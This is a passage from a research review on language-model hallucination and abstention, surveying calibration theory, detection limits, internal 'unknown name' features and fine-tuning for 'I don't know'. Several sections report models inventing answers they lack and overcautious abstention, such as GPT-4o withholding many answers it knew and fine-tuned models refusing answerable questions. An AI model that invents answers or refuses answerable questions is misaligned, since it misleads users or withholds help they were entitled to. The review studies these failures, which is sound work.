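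The proof that a model can come close to the bound constructs one that does. This model repeats the answers it has seen. On any other question, it abstains with probability 1 − α, as the writers would, and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. The model in the Marrow example behaves this way. If α were 10% instead of 96%, it would name a wrong date only about 10% of the time. If α were zero, it would never name a wrong date, but nobody would ever answer the question.

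More abstention in the training text can also do harm if it replaces answers. If a question comes up ten times and writers answer it 96% of the time, the answer almost certainly appears at least once. If they answer only 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that it never appears. In that case the model guesses one time in ten, which raises the overall error rate from almost zero to about 3.5%.

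This model suggests that hallucination may occur because a calibrated predictor abstains as often as writers do, rather than as often as it lacks the answer. But the supplement shows only that a calibrated model can behave this way. To see whether it must, we can compare three models on questions like the one about Marrow, with writers still abstaining 4% of the time.

| Behaviour on unseen questions | Says "I don't know" | Names a wrong date | δ | Average training loss |
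|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the writers | 4% | 95.7% | 0 | 5.83 |
| Almost always guesses | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0 | 5.94 |
| Almost always abstains | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.96 | 12.30 |

By the measure used in the proof, the model that almost always guesses is as well calibrated as the one that copies the writers. A model that is calibrated in this narrow sense can't abstain much more often than the writers did, unless it makes errors elsewhere that balance the total, but it doesn't have to abstain 4% of the time. The training loss favours copying because it is lowest when the model abstains exactly as often as the writers. The loss is more than twice as high for the model that almost always abstains, although that model almost never says anything false.

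The explanation therefore holds for a model that minimises its loss, although the rate α can vary by question. A model could learn to abstain more often on obscure questions, but its abstentions would still reflect what people tend not to know. This would prevent all hallucination only if the writers never answered a question whose answer the model hadn't seen.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated to ordinary text. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise calls hallucinations avoidable because models can abstain. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) points out that a system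 can avoid errors by always abstaining, so the important measure is how many questions it can still answer correctly.

The bound applies to pretrained models because pretraining pushes δ towards zero. As evidence that real models are calibrated after pretraining, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Those measurements come from multiple-choice questions with the possible answers A, B, C and D, so they don't measure δ for open questions about rare facts.

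Real facts are also less arbitrary than the ones in the theorem. A surname may suggest a birthplace, and a graduation date narrows down a year of birth, so a model can sometimes do better than a uniform guess. Other simplifications make the model's task easier, since the theorem assumes error-free training text, one way of writing each fact, and users whose questions match those in the text.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by training very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and having them generate new records. As the share of training records that occurred only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Calibration also worsened, which may be why false records increased less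 than the singleton rate alone would suggest.

They then deliberately made models less calibrated. They fine-tuned T5-small, an early Google language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Calibration worsened and the share of false biographies fell by roughly 40%, as the theory allows. In two versions of GPT-2, however, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%.

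This method doesn't teach abstention. A model that writes biographies freely can make fewer errors by sticking to the people whose facts it has learned best, but a model that has to complete "Ilse Marrow's birthday is" can't switch to someone else. When Miao and Kearns tested T5-small with such prompts, its error rate ended up roughly the same as before the repetition, while a model trained normally kept improving slowly.

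### Can a learner detect false statements from true ones?

A separate program might be able to catch a model's false statements. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) used a version of Gold's learning game to study when this is possible. An adversary picks one "world" from a list of candidates, each a set of true statements. The detector receives the true statements as Gold's learner receives sentences, and it can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. It wins if it eventually settles on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

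They prove that a detector can succeed for every world on the list exactly when a learner can identify the true world. One direction is straightforward. Once a learner has identified the true world, the detector can search all possible statements for one that the model produces but that isn't true in that world.

Conversely, a learner could use a detector to identify the true world. It would treat each candidate world as a language model that says everything true in that world, and run the detector on that model to check for hallucinations. In the family of languages with different numbers of "very"s, the sentences the learner sees eventually rule out any language that is too small, but never the unlimited one. If the true language is number 6, a working detector would eventually rule out the unlimited language because it also contains wrong sentences. The learner could then pick the first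 candidate on the list that has survived both checks, and would eventually settle on the right one. Gold proved that no learner can do this for that family, so no detector can exist for it either.

Labelled errors remove the obstacle. If the detector also receives every false statement, marked as false, it only has to check whether the model would produce any of them. A model that hallucinates produces at least one false statement, and the detector will eventually receive that statement with its label. This method doesn't use the list of candidate worlds, so it also works for arbitrary facts.

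But a detector may need an enormous number of labels for arbitrary facts. To catch a model that says Marrow was born on 15 June, it needs a label for that statement, and a label for 14 June doesn't help. Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but they leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs.

Learning from how often things occur, as Clark and Lappin propose for grammar, isn't enough to make the detector work, since Karbasi and colleagues report that their results also hold for randomly generated examples. The learner also needs a lower limit on how often a permitted sentence would appear. For a Nobel Prize, it can estimate that limit from how much people write about other winners. No such limit exists for a piano tuner's birthday, because most true statements about private people never appear in any corpus. The blog post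 *indirect negative evidence* (Faculty of Language, 2016) discusses Yang's similar objection about grammar, that so many permitted words and combinations are rare that learners can hardly tell them from impossible ones.

A model can avoid errors without identifying the true world. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed this with an algorithm that works for any family of languages that can be listed. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that this algorithm sometimes covered a vanishingly small part of the language, but that a later one by Kleinberg and Wei always covers at least half, by one measure.

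This guarantee doesn't cover arbitrary facts. If infinitely many people could each have any of 365 birthdays, there are too many possible worlds to put in a list. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that, for some families too large to list, an adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct new statement. Birthdays appear to be such a case, since the adversary can always choose a date that the algorithm hasn't guessed. These algorithms have to produce a new statement at every step, but a model can avoid this requirement if it can say "I don't know". To abstain correctly, it only needs to recognise that it hasn't learned the true date, which it can do without knowing which of the 365 dates are false.

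### Do answers count against abstention?

The training loss may create another obstacle, though this is an inference and not a published finding. Abstention is rare in the training text, and every time an answer follows a question there, training also lowers the probability of "I don't know" in that place.

Treat an abstention and an answer as single units that compete for the place after a question. Suppose a model currently gives abstention a probability of 0.2. When an answer follows, the logit for abstention changes by −0.2 times the step size, and when an abstention follows, it changes by +0.8 times the step size. If writers answer 96% of the time, the average change is

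0.96 × (−0.2) + 0.04 × 0.8 = −0.16

times the step size. Abstention keeps losing ground until its probability reaches 0.04, where the two kinds of change balance. At that point there are 24 answers pushing it down slightly for every abstention that pushes it up strongly.

This resembles preemption, with the answer as the rival form, because someone who writes "9 March" could have written "I don't know" instead. In grammar, a learner can reasonably conclude from such a choice that the unused form is wrong, since the speaker and the learner use the same language. But writing an answer instead of "I don't know" shows only that the writer knew the answer or claimed to. A model that treats this as evidence against abstaining in general is basing a conclusion about its own knowledge on someone else's knowledge.

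How much harm this does depends on how widely the effect spreads. Most questions answered in writing are presumably about well-known things, and abstaining on those would be a mistake anyway. Training on answers about presidents does harm if it also makes a model less likely to abstain on questions about little-known piano tuners. Some spread is likely because the model uses many of the same parameters for both, but a model that distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones could limit it.

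In the experiments on "made her laugh", removing the rival form for a single verb mostly failed to make the unseen form more probable, which gives some reason for caution. But "made her laugh" and "laughed her" compete only weakly for the same place in a sentence, while an answer and "I don't know" compete directly for the place after a question.

Researchers could test this idea with controlled rearing, by training models on versions of a corpus that contain the same abstentions but different numbers of answered questions about well-known people. Ordinary statements of the same facts would replace the removed questions and answers. If answered questions make models less likely to abstain in general, the models trained on fewer of them should abstain more often when asked about people who don't appear in the corpus.

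## What do models already represent about the limits of their knowledge?

A model can't learn Ilse Marrow's birthday from text that never mentions it, but the model might still represent her name as unfamiliar. If it does, abstention is much easier to teach, because training only has to connect that signal to the words "I don't know". Researchers have looked for such a signal in several ways, sometimes in models that had no post-training.

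### Calibration over meanings

Early work relied on multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that pretrained models were well calibrated on these questions, and that larger models were better calibrated. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, such as A or C, so its probability can serve as a measure of the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure on open-ended questions, because the probability is split among answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

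In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning, usually with a second language model. They took the share of replies with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. If a model picked Marrow's birthday at random, even its most common date would typically appear only twice in 50 replies, for a confidence of 4%. The spread of dates shows that the model lacks the answer, even though each reply may sound equally sure.

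The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics problems. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. These results extend the evidence beyond the multiple-choice questions that Kalai and colleagues relied on.

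The proposed explanation is based on the training loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer, to a total of 60%, would reduce the average loss by about 0.02 per question. Pretraining should find this improvement if the model can make it easily. But the adjustment has to start at the first token, before the model has written an answer, so the model needs some internal estimate of which answer it is about to give and how likely that answer is.

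Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. On school mathematics problems, models whose spread was easier to predict were also better calibrated. Models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, presumably because a model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

This is good evidence that pretraining alone produces a signal related to what the model knows, but post-training can damage that signal. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after fine-tuning on example responses, but further training on preferences made the model markedly miscalibrated. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining, whereas preference training uses a different one. The explanation assumes that the questions resemble the training text, so the researchers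 would not expect good calibration on questions chosen because many people believe the wrong answer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal inside Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. They asked the pretrained versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

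They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into a few features from a large set. Each feature tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. Some were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The most general unknown-name feature was active on the invented names of a player ("Wilson Brown"), a film ("20 Angry Men") and a Beatles song ("Turquoise Submarine").

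Pretraining may produce these features because they help with prediction. When a model completes a sentence about a player, certain components called attention heads retrieve facts from the place where the name appears. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Artificially strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to the name, even when the name was known. When a model has no facts to retrieve, it can presumably predict better by relying on general patterns.

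The same features affect abstention in the post-trained chat model. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter version made it abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even when asked about a famous player. Removing the feature's influence from the model's weights made abstention much rarer. Without intervention, the model abstained when asked about Wilson Brown, but strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

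The researchers found the features in the pretrained model, so post-training can't have created them. Google's post-training for Gemma 2 included examples of abstention, which seem to have taught the model to respond to these existing features by abstaining.

Anthropic researchers described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that the model has a default pathway for declining to answer, which is suppressed when the model recognises a familiar name. The default gets direct input from features that mark the assistant's side of a conversation, so it probably comes from post-training. But the researchers studied only the finished model and could not see which parts existed before post-training.

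A model can recognise a person's name without knowing a particular fact about them. It may have read thousands of pages about a film star, for example, without encountering the star's blood type. If the familiar name still suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, the model may make one up. VentureBeat explains some hallucinations about well-known people this way. A signal that marks unknown names would therefore help with Ilse Marrow's birthday but not with the film star's blood type.

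Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that predict wrong answers. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best feature in a small Gemma chat model reached 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation."

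That feature suggests that a model can use the same representation for information people lack and for answers it is likely to get wrong. If pretraining creates this link, statements about what people don't know could be more useful to a model than they seem. But the researchers looked for these uncertainty features only in chat models, so post-training may have created the link.

The name features also come close to detecting that something is absent from the training text. The researchers sorted names by what the model could recall, not by how often they appeared in that text. But they also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models were trained, and the unknown-name features were active more often on these.

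### Does confidence decide when a model abstains?

A model could have a confidence signal and still abstain for other reasons, such as a question's topic or wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four phases, using four post-trained models, including GPT-4o, and 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each.

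In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it for overconfidence. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first phase was the strongest predictor of abstention they tried, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain.

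Confidence still left much of the behaviour unexplained. On a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is a perfect fit, confidence alone scored 0.11 and the next best predictor scored 0.02.

In the third phase, the researchers changed the confidence signal directly in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They averaged its internal activity separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then subtracted one average from the other. While the model processed new questions, they added this difference to its activity or subtracted it. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

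This shows that the manipulated activity affects abstention, but that activity may not be a pure measure of confidence. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for the abstention option. The difference they added could therefore partly represent a tendency to pick that option, whatever the reason.

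In the final phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, as they should. GPT-4o was overcautious: when its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma 3 hardly ever abstained under the original instructions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. Evidently, how a model uses its confidence can depend on the wording of the instructions.

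### Why do models answer unanswerable questions?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining at the moment before the first token of the reply. They collected the tokens that typically begin an abstention into a set A and put all other tokens into a set C. For a question x, they defined the margin as

Δ(x) = max z_c(x) − max z_a(x),

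where the first maximum runs over the logits of tokens in C and the second over those in A. If the best answering token has a logit of 14 and the best abstaining token has 12.5, the margin is 1.5 and favours an answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The tests covered ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, while others came with passages that lacked the necessary information. The mean AUROC was 0.811, so a randomly chosen answerable question had about an 81% chance of a larger margin in favour of answering than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. But across the models, the margin still favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41%.

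A logit is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could look for the components that produce the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. During this training, they also pushed all the gates first to open and then to close. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this push, about 5% of the total in a typical model.

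Components that favoured answering tended to come earlier in the model than those that favoured abstaining. Even when a model correctly abstained, the margin in favour of answering grew through the first 80% of the layers, then fell sharply. When it wrongly answered, the late correction was too weak. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are a failure of control rather than knowledge.

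Some of their own results complicate this account. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models wrongly chose to answer from 30% to 20%, but it raised the share of answerable questions on which they wrongly abstained from 32% to 42%. The models became more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Removing the answering components lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, so these components help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones as well as pushing the models towards answering.

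### What happens when someone asks?

A model may identify a problem with a question when asked about it, yet not mention the problem otherwise. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The researchers first asked the models to answer each question, and separately asked them whether it was ambiguous. The results for five of the models, without any supporting text, were:

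| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led it to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

The paper takes its title from the gap between the first and last columns. But the second column shows that most of these models didn't recognise ambiguity very well. Qwen2.5-14B judged clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones. Averaged over the two kinds of question, the ten models' accuracy ranged from 51% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but it almost never used this ability when answering.

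This may be partly because the models were instructed to answer each question directly, and a user who gives that instruction may prefer a reasonable guess to a clarifying question. When Su and Cardie also supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked for clarification even less often, although the passages often contain evidence that there were several films.

Asking a model whether it knows a fact is no more reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, one model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered that it didn't know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it answered that it didn't know, but invented a detailed answer when the same words were added at the start. Ferrando and colleagues similarly found that Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was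 sure it knew an unknown name, even though it has internal features for unknown names.

A model's statements about its confidence can carry some information. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to state in words how confident they were in their answers from the first phase of the experiment. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did, but in all four models they improved predictions of when the model would abstain.

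### Is the signal missing or unused?

If models have an internal signal of whether they know an answer but don't act on it, better training or instructions could prevent many hallucinations without teaching them new facts. If they lack that signal, the same methods would mostly make them abstain more often on questions they could have answered.

GPT-4o fits the first description. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong when it had to choose an answer, and 300 right and 134 wrong when it could abstain. Abstaining removed 63% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its right ones. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, GPT-4o would have been right on about 94% of the 434 questions it was most confident about, compared with 69% of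 the 434 it did answer. The prompt may have encouraged some of the needless caution, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

In the same experiment, Gemma 3 mostly lacked the signal. Its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62, and a direct reading of its internal activity just before the answer did no better. It answered a third of the questions when pushed towards low confidence, compared with 93% under the opposite push, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 54% to 59%, because it abstained on questions it would have got right almost as readily as on ones it would have got wrong.

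In the commit-abstain study of ten models, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to abstain, using the separate contributions of the components they had identified. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. By that measure, the models already contained enough information to avoid about two-fifths of their errors. But most of the improvement was on answerable questions, where wrong decisions to abstain fell from 32% to 13%. On unanswerable questions, the reported averages imply that wrong decisions to answer fell only from about 30% to 25%. For most of the unanswerable questions that the models wrongly answered, either the information was missing or the classifier couldn't extract it.

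The claim that models represent the limits of their knowledge and merely fail to express them is therefore too simple. The evidence on whether models act on the signal also comes from post-trained models, which may have learned from examples to abstain or lost some of their calibration. There is good evidence of calibration and name recognition in pretrained models, but little evidence that either leads to abstention, and Chen and colleagues found no such link in their small models.

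Much of the evidence also concerns questions that nobody could answer as asked, and Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. If a passage about a treaty doesn't give the date it was signed, a model can tell by comparing the question with the passage, but it has no such clue when asked for Ilse Marrow's birthday.

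## What does fine-tuning on examples of abstention teach?

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to get a pretrained model to act on its internal signal of what it knows. Developers find questions the model can't answer, write "I don't know" as the correct response to each, and train the model to predict it. The hard part is finding out what the model knows before writing the examples.

### Labels that fit one model

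Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early form of this method in *R-Tuning*. They asked a pretrained model each question in a training set once and compared its answer with the correct one. In the training example, they added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't. The fine-tuned model then gave an answer followed by a statement of confidence. In a variant, they replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method in this second form, with "I don't know" as the target, and calls it broadly adopted.

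A single attempt is a crude test of knowledge. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers to each of about 87,000 trivia questions from Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta chat model. If the share of correct answers reached a chosen cut-off, the training target was one of the model's own correct answers. Otherwise, it was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. The choice of cut-off makes a large difference, as four questions with invented scores illustrate:

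| Question | Share right in ten samples | Target with a cut-off of 0.1 | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 0.9 | Answer | Answer | "I don't know" |
| When did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse? | 0.6 | Answer | Answer | "I don't know" |
| Who designed Alaska's flag? | 0.2 | Answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| When is Ilse Marrow's birthday? | 0 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

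Cheng and colleagues used a cut-off of 1.0 in their main experiments, so all four questions would have become examples of abstention. Luck also affects the labels. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so two questions it knows equally well can easily receive opposite labels.

These labels supply the direct negative evidence that ordinary text lacks. A target of "I don't know" marks answering a particular question as the wrong response, much as the father's "You said no to him?" corrected "I said him no". The father's correction holds for every speaker of English, but "I don't know" is the right response to the question about Alaska's flag only for a model that can't answer it. A larger model, or the same model after more training, may be able to name the flag's designer.

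Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on labels made for a different model. After fine-tuning on its own labels, Llama-2-7b-chat abstained on 43% of the test questions it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten. The figure rose to 61% with labels made for a Mistral model and 81% with labels made for a Baichuan model. The other models' labels also included more abstentions, so the mismatch between labels and model was probably not the only cause.

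### Does an unknown answer teach a model to guess?

Ordinary fine-tuning examples have a similar problem, because the facts their writers know differ from the facts the model has learned. Suppose Ilse Marrow's nephew writes an example in which the assistant gives her birthday as 9 March. The model can memorise that date, but it may also learn to name a date whenever someone asks for an unfamiliar person's birthday. Conversely, if someone who doesn't know who wrote *Middlemarch* writes "I don't know" as the answer to that question, the example trains the model to withhold an answer it has already learned.

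In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined the first kind of mismatch. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers it already knew. They counted a question as unknown only if the model never answered it correctly in 170 attempts, so of the four questions above, probably only the one about Marrow would qualify.

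The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got worse at other questions. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where accuracy is a percentage, and k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4 percentage points. The observed fall was from 43.0% at the best point in training to 38.8% at the end. In a model fine-tuned only on unknown answers, accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 96% to 56%.

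The researchers then replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". At the best point in training, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. The model gave about five fewer wrong answers for each right answer it lost. Further training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

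In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions to see what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. When tested on new questions, the model usually answered familiar ones correctly, but its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

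When a model can't tell which answer is right, it lowers its loss by matching how often each response appears in its training data. A pretrained model therefore learns to say "I don't know" as often as writers do. In fine-tuning, developers can set that rate close to 100% for unfamiliar questions and keep it near zero for familiar ones.

Fine-tuning on examples of abstention teaches a model to abstain more often when it doesn't know the answer only if the examples match what it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues trained one model to respond "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another on the same number of "I don't know" responses assigned at random. The first abstained more often as questions became less familiar, but the second abstained at about the same rate regardless of familiarity.

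### Guessing or forgetting?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why new facts do harm. It reproduces the earlier result with newer open models. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning set reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts.

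To find out why, they taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points, while with random labels it never fell by more than 4. If the harm came simply from practice at giving answers the model hadn't known, both kinds of name should have caused it.

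Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. In their account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, in proportion to how similar its internal representations of the two names are. To test this, they made names of intermediate similarity by replacing parts of the realistic names with random characters. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy had fallen by 2.1 points with random labels, 3.8 and 7.2 points with the intermediate names, and 10.3 points with fully realistic names.

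They greatly reduced the damage with self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. In further training, they penalised it for drifting away from the copy:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × divergence from the copy,

where the divergence measures how far the two models' token probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

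These results weaken the claim that learning unknown answers makes a model less accurate on facts it knows by teaching it to guess. They don't refute Kang and colleagues, who tested questions the model had never been able to answer. The random labels also look so unlike ordinary names that a model that learned to guess from them might not guess about real places. Self-distillation doesn't teach abstention, because the fine-tuning examples still contain only answers, so a model trained this way may remember where Milan is and still invent a birthday for Ilse Marrow.

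The results also show that labels can go out of date, because a question that developers sorted as known at the start may be unknown by the end if fine-tuning makes the model forget some of what it knew. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" should limit this, because the model has fewer new facts to learn. Appending "I am unsure" to the correct answer, as in the main form of R-Tuning, still trains the model on facts it lacks. However, Zhang and colleagues trained on their data for only one pass, and Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn few unknown facts that early.

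### Which examples make a model abstain?

In most fine-tuning sets, abstentions are scattered among many kinds of conversations. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues traced abstention back to individual examples in such a set using influence functions, the method that researchers had used to trace grammatical preferences to training sentences. For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked 64,000 examples by their estimated effect on the model's probability of abstaining on 300 test questions, most of which had no known answer or assumed something false.

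They then selected the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, or 2.5% of the set. One example ranked as encouraging abstention was a reply declining to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. One ranked as discouraging it was a confident reply to a muddled question about whether two pieces of music were similar.

The researchers fine-tuned the models again after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight in the loss, or rewriting only the responses. Deleting and reweighting had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes changed abstention in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions reliably made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as willing replies made the models abstain less. The table below gives the abstention results for the largest model, OLMo2-7B. The last column is estimated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

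| Responses rewritten as abstentions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | about 11% |
| 1,600 random examples | 50.2% | about 15% |
| 1,600 that most encouraged abstention | 59.7% | about 20% |
| 1,600 that most discouraged abstention | 63.3% | about 24% |

If answers in the training data discourage abstention, removing the ones that discourage it most should make a model abstain more. Removing them didn't reliably have this effect, although the test covered only a small share of the fine-tuning set and none of the pretraining text. An example of abstention evidently teaches a model much more than removing an answer does.

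Rewriting the selected examples had a much larger effect than rewriting random ones. Many of the selected examples involved questions that can't be answered, including some where the original response should have been an abstention but wasn't.

But the models did not become much better at deciding when to abstain. Rewriting the selected examples changed the overall accuracy of these decisions by less than 1.5 percentage points in all four models. The gain on unanswerable questions came with more needless abstention on answerable ones. Luo and colleagues consider this drawback minor because a combined measure of precision and recall improved. They didn't check whether a model knew the answer before rewriting an example, and nobody could answer most of their test questions as asked. The study therefore provides little evidence about arbitrary facts that a particular model lacks.

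### Abstaining and answering in the same reply

An October 2026 study shows how misleading a high rate of abstention can be. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three models 900 questions about images that didn't contain the answers. They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, either by imitating good responses or by one of three methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses (DPO, ORPO and SimPO). These are the abstention rates without any added instruction:

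| Model | Original | Imitation | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

The results depended heavily on the method and the model. DPO raised the rate by 54 percentage points in the Qwen model but by less than 5 in the larger InternVL model.

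Many replies also combined an abstention with an attempt to answer, like saying "The photo doesn't show what year this is, but it was 1974." Such mixed replies made up as many as 31% of the smaller InternVL model's responses after imitation training and as many as 33% after ORPO, compared with at most 2% for the original model. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use the wording of abstention more thoroughly than it had taught it to withhold an answer.

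To check that the models hadn't learned to abstain on everything, Suresh and colleagues asked them to describe each of the 176 images. None of the fine-tuned models declined. But this was an easy test, because any visible image can be described, and it doesn't show what the models would do with a specific question whose answer is visible but hard to find.

### How training to refuse differs

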